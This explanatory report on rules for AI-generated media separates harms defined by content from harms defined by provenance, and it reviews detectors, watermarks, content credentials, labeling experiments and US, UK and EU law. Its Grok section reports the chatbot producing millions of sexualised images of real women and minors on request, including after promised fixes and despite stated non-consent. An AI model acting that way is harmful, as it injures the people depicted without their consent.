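# Harms defined by content and harms defined by provenance in rules for AI output

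## Two kinds of harm and the tools used against them

Lawmakers, companies and courts have to decide which AI-generated pictures, video, sound and text to forbid, which to mark as AI-made and which to leave alone. Some outputs do harm because of what they show or say, whoever made them. Others do harm only because they are not real, or do not come from the person they seem to come from. People easily confuse the two kinds of harm, partly because "deepfake" (an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic) is often used for both.

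Knowing how an AI output was made can prevent some harms but not others. A fraudster might use software to copy a daughter's voice and send her father a message in which she asks, in tears, for money at once. If he knows from the start that the message is fake, he keeps his money. A former classmate might use a "nudifying" app to turn a real woman's holiday photographs into a sexual image and post it without her consent. Even if everyone who sees the image knows from the start how it was made, her former classmates are still looking at a sexual picture of her.

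The second half is less obvious, and some people who make these pictures deny it. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, quote one who reasoned that a woman suffers no damage because she can say the image is fake. Yet the tools they describe often stamp their pictures as AI-generated, and viewers can often tell anyway, but the women still report distress, damaged reputations and financial costs. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2024 report *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, likewise describes victims' humiliation as the same with or without a label. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) records families and communities blaming women for images they knew to be fake. This evidence is consistent, but it is mostly testimony, and NIST concedes that hardly anyone has studied whether labels reduce the harm.

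The voice message is a familiar type of fraud. Spivack (2024), in *Synthetic Content*, describes callers who claim to have kidnapped a relative and demand a ransom, and others who pose as an employee's boss and ask for gift cards. Every version works only if the listener is wrong about who is speaking. Ding and Suresh list voice cloning, along with political fakes, among the problems that transparency is well suited to address. Disclosure doesn't remove all of the harm, since Spivack counts two victims of an impersonation, and the daughter may well resent the use of her voice even if her father never pays.

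A *content-defined harm* stays the same no matter how the output was made or who made it. A *provenance-defined harm* depends on whether the output is real, how it was made, or who it comes from. *Provenance* covers the tool, the maker or speaker, and any real event or person behind the output. The *disclosure test* is a quick way to sort a case: would the harm remain if everyone who saw the output knew how it was made? The test is a thought experiment, not a policy proposal, since a fraudster would not disclose this.

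The test also distinguishes between cases among deepfakes. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) accepts that some may not harm their subjects once it is clear that the images have been manipulated, but it counts psychological and reputational injury among the reasons pornographic deepfakes are wrong. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) drew a related distinction between labels that describe how an item was made and labels that describe its potential to mislead. Both types address deception, however, so a "misleading" label would help the woman in a pornographic deepfake no more than an "AI-generated" one.

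### The distinction in symbols

Write *C* for the content of an output, *P* for its provenance and *H(C, P)* for the harm it does, with everything else held constant. A harm is content-defined if, for a given *C*,

*H(C, p₁) = H(C, p₂)* for every pair of possible provenances *p₁* and *p₂*.

The harm then depends on *C* alone, and it can be written *h(C)*. Now add a perfect provenance signal *S*, one that reveals *P* without error. The best estimate of the harm from content and signal together is the same as the best estimate from content alone:

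*E[H | C, S] = E[H | C] = h(C)*.

So the perfect signal adds nothing to a judgement of harm. Better detectors and tougher watermarks can't change that, because the trouble isn't accuracy.

The result is different for the voice message. Suppose one in ten such messages is fraudulent, and a father who obeys a fraudulent one loses $5,000. If he has only the words and the voice to go by, his expected loss from obeying each message is $500. With a perfect signal, he would know that obeying would lose him nothing for the nine messages from his daughter and $5,000 for the one from an impostor, so he could respond to them differently.

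The formula applies only to judging harm. NIST points out that provenance records may still help investigators trace the misuse of a tool, whatever the images show. A signal can also be evidence about another fact that the formula holds constant. For example, a mark from an app that exists only to undress people in photographs is fair evidence that nobody asked for the woman's consent.

Most real cases also involve both kinds of harm. If the woman's employer believes the picture is genuine and dismisses her, that part of the damage is provenance-defined, and proof that the picture is fake might undo it. NIST says provenance tools can be used to debunk claims that an image is authentic, but adds that an image known to be fake may still do harm if it depicts a real person. It therefore usually makes sense to ask how much disclosure would reduce the harm.

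### Four questions inside "provenance"

The question "Is it real?" combines at least four questions: whether AI was used, who is speaking, whether the event happened, and whether a real person was involved in the production. The answers can differ for a single file.

Knowing that AI made something answers only the first of the four questions. A person who has lost her speech may send her father a message in an AI-generated voice, and she is still who she seems to be. A mimic on the telephone uses no AI but is not who he seems to be. NIST mentions interviews in which the BBC used AI to swap faces and protect the speakers' anonymity, though the conversations did take place. An untouched photograph of one riot, captioned as another, involves no AI but still misleads about what happened. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) make much the same point about their own field in *SynthID-Image*, noting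 that even a reliable detector of AI content would not reveal an image's origins in finer detail.

Taking part in the production of an output is easy to confuse with being depicted in it. The woman in the opening case took no part in making the picture, but anyone who knows her can recognise her in it. The image shows her likeness, so her likeness counts as content. A real person's involvement in production matters most for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where a camera recording means that someone abused a child and that there may be a child to find. NIST warns that offenders could mark real recordings as AI-generated to make an investigation less likely.

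Some harms require the material to be real. If a thief copies private photographs from a phone and posts them, part of the injury is that strangers see something that actually happened and that the owner chose to keep private. That part would be absent if the photographs were fabricated, though the humiliation might remain. Similarly, a leaked medical file exposes the patient's condition only if it is accurate. These harms depend on provenance, but the disclosure test gives the wrong answer for them, because truthfully telling everyone that the photographs are genuine makes the harm worse. The test involves changing what viewers know, whereas the definition involves changing the facts themselves. The two nearly always give the same answer for fakes, and the definition takes precedence when they differ.

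### Consent and truth

Two other facts matter greatly in law, but no tool for either kind of harm can detect them from a file.

The first is consent. Non-consensual intimate imagery consists of real or synthetic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without consent. NIST calls consent the defining feature of this category and notes that it is not typically evident from the image. A couple could make a picture together, and a former partner could make an identical one without consent. Someone may also agree to the making of an image but not to its distribution. Information about consent has to come from a person, usually the one depicted.

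The second is the truth of a claim. An authentic, unedited video can show a named official saying something false about a vaccine. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, state that validated provenance data is "not proof that the content is true". Likewise, an AI-written sentence can be accurate.

In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from restricting most speech because of its content, but the Supreme Court has long left a few categories largely outside that protection. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it listed obscenity, defamation and fraud among them. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), courts judge obscenity by what a work depicts and whether it has serious value, which is close to a pure question of content. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and public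 officials must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood meant to make somebody act. The list has no separate category for fake material, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. No majority of the justices in that case would treat falsehood alone as enough to take speech outside the First Amendment.

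### What each tool takes in and reports

NIST divides the life of a synthetic item into three stages: creation, publication and consumption. These correspond roughly to the generator, the platform and the recipient. Five tools operate at these stages.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-media detector | The file alone | A score for how likely it is that AI made the item | Platform or recipient |
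| Watermark | A new output, for marking; later, any file, for checking | Whether this generator's signal is present, sometimes with an identifier | Marking at the generator; checking at the platform or recipient |
| Content credentials | A file with a signed record | Whether the signature is valid, who signed, and what the signer asserts | Signing in the camera, generator or editing program; checking at the platform or recipient |
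| Output classifier | The text or image itself | A score for each forbidden category | Generator, before delivery; platform, after upload |
| Hash matching | A file and a list of known files' fingerprints | A match or no match | Mostly the platform |

A *synthetic-media detector* needs no help from whoever made the file. It uses some clues that a careful person might notice, such as reflections that don't fit the lighting or speech without breaths. It also uses statistical traces, such as the noise pattern that a camera sensor leaves in a photograph. The detector outputs a number, and somebody must choose the cutoff above which to act. Detection depends on flaws in how generators imitate real media, and NIST reports that detectors do worse on output from generators absent from their training data.

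*Watermarks* require the generator's cooperation, because the generator has to put the signal in. In Google's SynthID-Image, as Gowal and colleagues describe it, an encoder alters the pixels of a finished image too slightly for people to see, and a matching decoder later looks for the alteration. Many text watermarks are instead added during generation, by shifting the odds of each next word so that a long enough passage carries a pattern. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains the check as a statistical test. The decoder computes a p-value, roughly the chance of a pattern this strong in material without a watermark, and a very small value is strong evidence that the mark is there. Finding no mark proves little, because the item may come from another company's model, an open model whose user deleted the watermarking code, or a person with a camera.

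The word "watermarking" causes confusion because its meaning varies. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, read 43 American and European bills and laws and six other policy documents, and found the word used for hidden signals, visible logos, metadata and sometimes all methods of tracking origin at once. A visible logo functions as a *label*, a notice that people can see or hear. Labels don't detect AI output, so someone has to know or find out that an item is AI-made before attaching one.

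*Content credentials* follow an open standard called C2PA. The camera or program records how the file was made, binds the record to the content and signs the result with a secret key. The recipient's software uses a matching public key to check that nobody has since altered the file or the record, and consults a list of trusted certificate issuers. Susser and colleagues write that a signature should become invalid when someone changes the file, while an AI watermark should survive the change. They also write that the signature assures the accuracy of the record. This seems too generous, because on NIST's more careful account the signature shows only that the signer vouches for the record, and signers can be mistaken. The record is also easy to remove, and many platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads. Young and colleagues therefore favour pairing credentials with a hidden watermark,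 which carries an identifier that leads back to the lost record.

An *output classifier* classifies an item by what it shows or says. OpenAI's moderation tool is a typical example. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it scores a response from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, and graphic violence. The paper uses the highest score as its measure of harm, so a response needs to score high in only one category to count as harmful. No category covers whether the item is fake or whether it comes from the person it seems to come from. A transcript of the father's voice message would probably score low in every category, and so would the same words from his real daughter.

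*Hash matching* reduces a file to a short fingerprint, or hash, and looks for it on a list made from files that people have already identified as illegal or abusive. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies, since changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashes stay similar after resizing or compression, but they produce some false matches. A newly generated image passes because it isn't on any list. However, hash matching is the only one of the five tools that can reflect a decision about consent, because victims can add hashes of their own images through services such as StopNCII.org.

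A provenance signal can fail in two ways that debates about deepfakes tend to merge. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) argues that even fully successful provenance would not cover the harms the paper documents, including voice-clone scams and intimate images that people make of their peers. Much of the harm from the intimate images would remain even if the signal arrived intact. A scam victim would need exactly that signal, but an ordinary phone call has no signed record and gives the victim no file to check.

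## Experiments that tell viewers an item is fake

Researchers have run rough versions of the disclosure test. They show all viewers the same fake, tell only some of them that it is fake, and compare the two groups' answers. Since the content is the same, a difference between the groups comes from what they know about its provenance. A warning should make a large difference to a harm defined by provenance and almost none to one defined by content.

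### One label on two kinds of deepfake

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge pornographic and non-pornographic deepfake videos. Respondents considered the pornographic videos, made without the subject's consent, extremely harmful, and they overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labelling the videos as fictional made the non-pornographic ones seem substantially less wrong, but the pornographic ones seemed no less wrong.

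The distinction predicts this pattern, with one complication. The non-pornographic videos also seemed much less wrong when they showed nothing defamatory. A fake video of a man taking illegal drugs is worse than one of him doing something harmless, although both are fake. So content still affects the size of a provenance-defined harm, because it determines what a deceived viewer will wrongly believe.

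In a follow-up study, Kugler and Pace compared deepfake pornography with real intimate images shared without consent. This came closer to testing the definition itself, because it varied the facts and not just the label. People judged the two equally harmful and the deepfakes slightly more blameworthy. The deepfakes may have drawn more blame because that case involved both making and sharing the material, while the other involved only sharing it. The equal harm ratings could also conceal the loss of privacy that only real images involve.

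Kugler and Pace concluded that American courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate images, and leave most other deepfakes to defamation law. But their results are limited as evidence about harm, because they measured public opinion of these videos, and people can condemn an act without knowing how much it hurts anyone. The label may have failed to change participants' minds simply because it gave no information about consent.

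### The injury to victims

Public judgement can be a poor guide to injury. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier survey experiment in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants judged male victims of sexual deepfakes to be less harmed than female victims, and Black women less harmed than Asian or white women. These ratings are unlikely to reflect how much the victims actually suffered.

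Most young people, who are more likely to know a victim or be one, say that deepfake nudes cause harm. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-protection organisation Thorn, 84% said so, mainly citing the emotional and psychological effects on the victim and possible damage to reputation. However, according to *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), the law on intimate images in England and Wales excluded such images until 2023 on the grounds that they are fake. Criminologists call this kind of reasoning "denial of injury" when offenders use it.

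The 2025 and 2026 papers draw on the same interviews, held in June 2024 with 15 Australian victims and 10 perpetrators. The victims described anxiety, shame, damaged relationships and trouble at work, much as victims of real intimate images do in earlier research. They said that because the images were fake, they also worried about whether other people would think the images were real, and had to prove that they were not.

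Those two burdens are provenance-defined, and a trustworthy label could relieve them. It would do much less for the shame of being looked at. A victim whom Flynn and colleagues call Zara was anxious because someone could share such an image at any time. A label would not relieve that anxiety, since nobody can label an image that has not yet appeared. The interviews do not show how much of the injury a label would remove. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare victims whose viewers knew the images were fake with victims whose viewers did not, and no ethical experiment could create those groups. The interviews support the view that most of the harm is content-defined, but the evidence is testimony from 15 people.

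### Labels about process and labels about harm

Researchers can directly measure the effect of labeling misleading news images, because the harm lies largely in what viewers come to believe. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, publishing their hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting any data. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, "like" it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they said how much they believed the post's claim.

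The first experiment, in October 2023, compared four labels. "AI-generated" is a *process label*, which describes how an item was made. "False" is a *harm label*, which warns that the item may mislead. "Artificial" and "Manipulated" fall somewhere between the two. The second experiment, in December 2023, systematically combined process and harm wording. Each label described the image as AI-generated or edited, warned that it might mislead people, or did both.

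Every label reduced belief slightly. The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined a process description ("AI-generated") with a harm warning ("could mislead") lowered it by 0.34. Adding a harm warning to a process label therefore reduced belief further, but the combined effect was no larger than the sum of the separate effects.

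The results for behaviour were weaker. The plain "AI-generated" label did not clearly change people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. The three other labels in the first experiment did reduce willingness to share and like it, but in the second experiment most effects on behaviour were small, and many disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. People share things for reasons other than believing them, including amusement. Both experiments also measured stated intentions rather than actual behaviour, and some participants said they had not noticed the label at first.

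If a label is meant to prevent deception, continued sharing matters less, provided the label stays attached to the post. With a sexual image of a real person, each new viewer adds to the injury, so a label that leaves sharing unchanged would be of very little use to that person. Wittenberg and colleagues tested no sexual images, so their results can't settle how viewers would respond to labels on them.

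Evidence from Germany casts some doubt on the advantage of harm labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 Instagram users a series of posts and asked whether the event in each image had really taken place. The "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings of labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that viewers treat any label as a general warning and pay little attention to its wording. The explanation may also be simpler, because the small print under "Misleading" said that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups were told about the use of AI.

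### True items with labels and false items without them

All the images Wittenberg and colleagues showed were both AI-generated and misleading, so viewers were always right to doubt a labeled one. Real platforms can also carry AI-generated illustrations of true stories and authentic photographs attached to false ones.

Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested all four combinations of true or false posts with AI-generated or human-made images. They showed each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, six per combination, plus two attention checks. They had trouble finding true posts with AI-generated images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them accurate. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a correct label on every AI-generated image, and a third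 saw labels with deliberate mistakes.

Labels helped with the posts they are meant for, which are false claims with AI-generated images. People in the two groups with labels correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims, compared with 82.1% in the control group. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Labels did not change belief in true claims with human-made images.

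So, at least in this experiment, people do trust true claims less when they are labelled and false claims more when they are not. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false. On the standard measure, where guessing scores zero, the control group averaged 0.47 and the groups shown labels averaged 0.41. That difference was barely statistically significant, and its size doesn't deserve much weight. More importantly, viewers treated whether AI made an image as an indication of whether the claim was true.

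Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra trust in false claims with human-made images. Viewers may assume that a post without a label has passed a check. Or they may be so busy looking for AI that they forget older tricks, such as a misleading caption on a real photograph. The experiment does not show which is right.

The third group, who saw labels with mistakes, were also more likely than the second group to believe false claims with AI-generated images. This difference alone doesn't show that a missing label creates trust, because a third of those images had lost the warning they carried in the second group. Losing a warning would raise belief even if nobody took its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

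Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to isolate the effect of a missing label. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with authentic news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, had a label. Seeing labels on some posts made the unlabelled posts seem slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. The increase was clear for authentic photographs but smaller for unlabelled AI images, where it could have been due to chance. The study was too small to establish whether the two increases differed.

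Some of that extra trust is reasonable. Six of the twelve posts were authentic, so a participant with no other information should give each an even chance of being authentic. Once three AI images are labelled, six of the remaining nine posts are authentic, and the chance rises to two in three. The participants did not know these proportions, but their ratings rose by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trusting unlabelled images a little more is a mistake mainly when few fakes are labelled, because a missing label is then almost no evidence that an image is authentic.

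### Influence after a warning

These labels may have had modest effects because people overlooked or distrusted them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, on whether a fake still influences viewers who have read and accepted a prominent warning.

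In the first two experiments, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. The researchers made the video by putting one actor's face on another. Some participants first read a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a generic reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning it was impossible to say.

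In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who watched the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among those who had read the specific warning. The deepfake therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with one, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect.

The effect remained even among people who believed the warning. To test this, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who had received a warning and then said that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said this. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of them cited the content of the video as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. The second experiment gave a similar but weaker result. The third used a different story, in which a vegan influencer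 confesses to eating meat, and half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on her fake confession.

There are two reasons for caution, and Clark and Lewandowsky raise the first themselves. Carter and the fake are both fictional, so participants may have treated the video as the part of a story that shows what Carter did, much as a cinema audience concludes that a character is a murderer while knowing that the film is fiction. In that case the result is less about deepfakes than about how people answer questions about stories. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but they could not rule it out.

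The second concerns what counts as accepting the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped the answers "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together. Someone who thinks a video is *maybe* a deepfake also thinks it may be genuine, and can sensibly hold the confession against Carter to some degree. The experiments therefore show that a deepfake influences people who lean towards thinking it is fake, but they are weaker evidence about people who are certain it is.

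Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern in a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which shares two authors with the original study. They ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning stated that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. It lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they remained well above those of a control group who saw no video.

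The first of these experiments probably overstated the effect, because part of the guilt score came from participants' own summaries of the accident. Someone who wrote that there were unconfirmed claims about a politician received a higher score than someone who did not mention him, and the control group had no accusation to mention. The second experiment dropped the summaries, and the effect remained. It also introduced the witness to some participants as a respected doctor and to others as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, to test whether discrediting her would weaken the deepfake's effect. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of that effect.

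Spearing and colleagues explain this with an older theory that people build a mental account of an event, and a correction can leave a gap in it. Here somebody had driven away from an injured woman, and the deepfake supplied the only suspect. If they are right, a warning should work better when it comes with the true story, but these experiments did not test that.

The participants in all five experiments judged fictional people. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of earlier studies, includes an experiment in which deepfakes of real politicians worsened viewers' attitudes towards them, even though the viewers did not find the videos credible. Doubting a video is different from learning that it is fake, but the result suggests that the lingering influence is not limited to fictional people.

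The damage to Carter is defined by provenance rather than content, even though disclosure only partly remedies it. Carter suffers because viewers falsely believe he took a bribe, and a recording of a real confession would not have given them a false belief. This is another case in which the disclosure test and the definition give different answers.

Platforms can also use the information that an item is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky argue that regulators who rely on transparency about deepfakes, as the EU does in its AI Act, should also consider removing or prohibiting them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues similarly think that platforms should prioritise removing harmful content over labelling it. A platform has to know that the Carter video is fake before it can remove it for that reason, so a detector or watermark can be useful even if the resulting label has a limited effect on viewers.

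A mistaken warning can lead viewers to discount a genuine recording. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some people the specific warning before the genuine recording. Their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw the recording without a warning. In the third experiment, the equivalent drop, from 2.00 to 1.56, was small enough to be due to chance. The generic reminder did not make viewers any more likely to think that the video they saw was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt for both the deepfake and the genuine recording.

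## Sexualised images of real people made with Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, events on the social network X came close to a public version of the disclosure test. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X offered its users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Interest surged two days later, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that users then asked Grok's public account to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and that the account posted the results publicly.

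Anyone who saw one of these posts could tell that AI had made the picture, because the account belonged to a well-known AI system, but the harm remained. On 5 January one woman demanded the immediate deletion of a sexualised image of herself, writing "I didn't give you my permission". She objected to the picture and to the lack of consent, and viewers would have learned nothing new from an "AI-generated" label.

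Some later viewers may have been deceived, because people could save the pictures and post them elsewhere without the account name. Nobody has measured how much of the distress came from that. But deception is a poor explanation for complaints that victims made within days about posts from Grok itself.

### The estimate of three million images

The best-known estimate, from the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok publicly posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted in that period, as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports. The tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of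 sexualized images*.

With a random sample this large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The definition of a sexualised image matters much more. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach picture would count.

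CCDH also did not examine the prompts, the source photographs or whether anyone had consented. Its figure includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented people that users made from text alone. MLex calls all 3 million images "deepfakes" in its headline, but the data don't show that all of them depict real people.

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times made a narrower estimate. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual imagery in 525,000 images from the first week of January, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Grok had posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the previous nine days.

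Evidence about what users asked for comes from much smaller samples. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, with clothing removed or added. Even in this sample, a reader has to infer the lack of consent from the circumstances. Grok very probably made millions of sexualised images, and an unknown but necessarily large number of them showed real people without their consent.

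### Restrictions and investigations

On 9 January (8 January in the New York Times account), X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. On 14 January it also stopped people from prompting Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of the images in its sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire, and that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. The second restriction began only at the end of that period, so most of the fall was probably due to the first restriction or to changes that X did not announce.

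Conger and colleagues found that after the restrictions, Grok's account largely stopped producing bikini pictures but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Reuters then had nine reporters run dozens of prompts, and Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that the abuse continued. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which also draws on Reuters, reports that Grok made such images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

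Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The Act treats AI-generated material shared by users in the same way as material made by people, according to *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten.

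However, the Act distinguishes between sharing an image and generating one. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Pictures that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, generally fall outside the Act unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. Even for pornographic pictures, the duty is to check users' ages.

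Ofcom's case against X is still open, and Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding. In a 14 October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts reach pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

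The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. It had produced no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although it was built into the platform. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which began to apply the same week Vergnolle wrote, is separate from the Digital Services Act.

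### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal law in the United States is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online and requires platforms to remove such images on request.

The Act calls a fake intimate image of an identifiable person a *digital forgery*. To convict someone of publishing one that shows an adult, a prosecutor has to prove several facts:

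- A reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic one.
- The person depicted did not consent to its publication.
- That person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

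The maximum sentence is two years in prison, the same as for publishing a real intimate image of an adult. This is close to the equal treatment that Kugler and Pace recommended. The two offences differ mainly in how they treat the image's history. For a real image, the prosecutor must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when the image was made or obtained. A fabricated scene never took place, so nobody could have expected privacy in it, and the test under the Act is instead whether the person consented to publication.

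The offence would not cover many of the pictures in the CCDH estimate. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute, which requires the image to show uncovered genitals or female nipples, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. A picture in which Grok has put a woman in an ordinary bikini does not meet this definition, even if she objects to it. It is also unclear who "published" the images on X, since a user wrote the request but Grok's account made the post.

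The removal duty took effect in May 2026, a year after the Act became law, so it did not apply during the events of January. A person depicted in an intimate image can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without their consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Hash matching works well for finding these copies, but a cropped or re-edited picture is no longer identical. Since May, the Federal Trade Commission has been able to treat a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

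The duty applies to any "intimate visual depiction" published without consent. It omits the criminal offence's requirements about realism, harm or public concern, and *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that it may cover more material than the offence does. The Associated Press quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as warning that platforms would rely on blunt automated filters because 48 hours is rarely enough to verify that an image is illegal.

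The objection has force because a moderator can confirm within minutes that a picture shows a naked woman, but can't tell from the picture whether she consented. The Act protects platforms that remove images in good faith and sets no specific penalty for false requests, so removing an image is the safer choice for them. But a platform that waited for proof of non-consent would leave victims exposed while it investigated, and such proof may not exist.

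### The DEFIANCE Act and labels

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no express right to sue. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, says that an earlier federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but that whether it covers forgeries is unsettled.

The U.S. Congress's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) would let victims sue people who knowingly make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes of them without consent, or who possess such images intending to share them. A victim could claim $150,000 without proving the size of the loss, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok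 Images* (2026). On 17 November it was still stalled in the House of Representatives, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

Under the bill, an image that meets the definition of an intimate digital forgery still counts as one even if a label, accompanying information or the setting makes clear that it is not authentic. The bill's findings state that labels do not mitigate the harm. In this report's terms, the Senate has classified the harm as content-defined. That finding is a political judgement and does not add to the interview and survey evidence on victims.

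### Realism as a feature of content

Yet the DEFIANCE Act also requires that a reasonable person be unable to distinguish the forgery from an authentic image. It may seem strange to require this realism if labels make no difference.

Whether a picture looks like a photograph depends on its content, but whether viewers believe it is one also depends on what they know about its origin. A photorealistic nude of a woman captioned "made by Grok" still looks like a photograph of her body, even though nobody who reads the caption will believe it is one. The test in the DEFIANCE Act is based on the picture's appearance and disregards the caption.

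There are good reasons to test appearance. Victims describe the injury as having others look at their bodies, and that injury seems greatest when the picture looks like a body rather than a drawing. The requirement also keeps cartoons and crude satire outside the law, which probably helps the law survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected an obscene parody of a preacher that no reasonable reader could have taken as fact.

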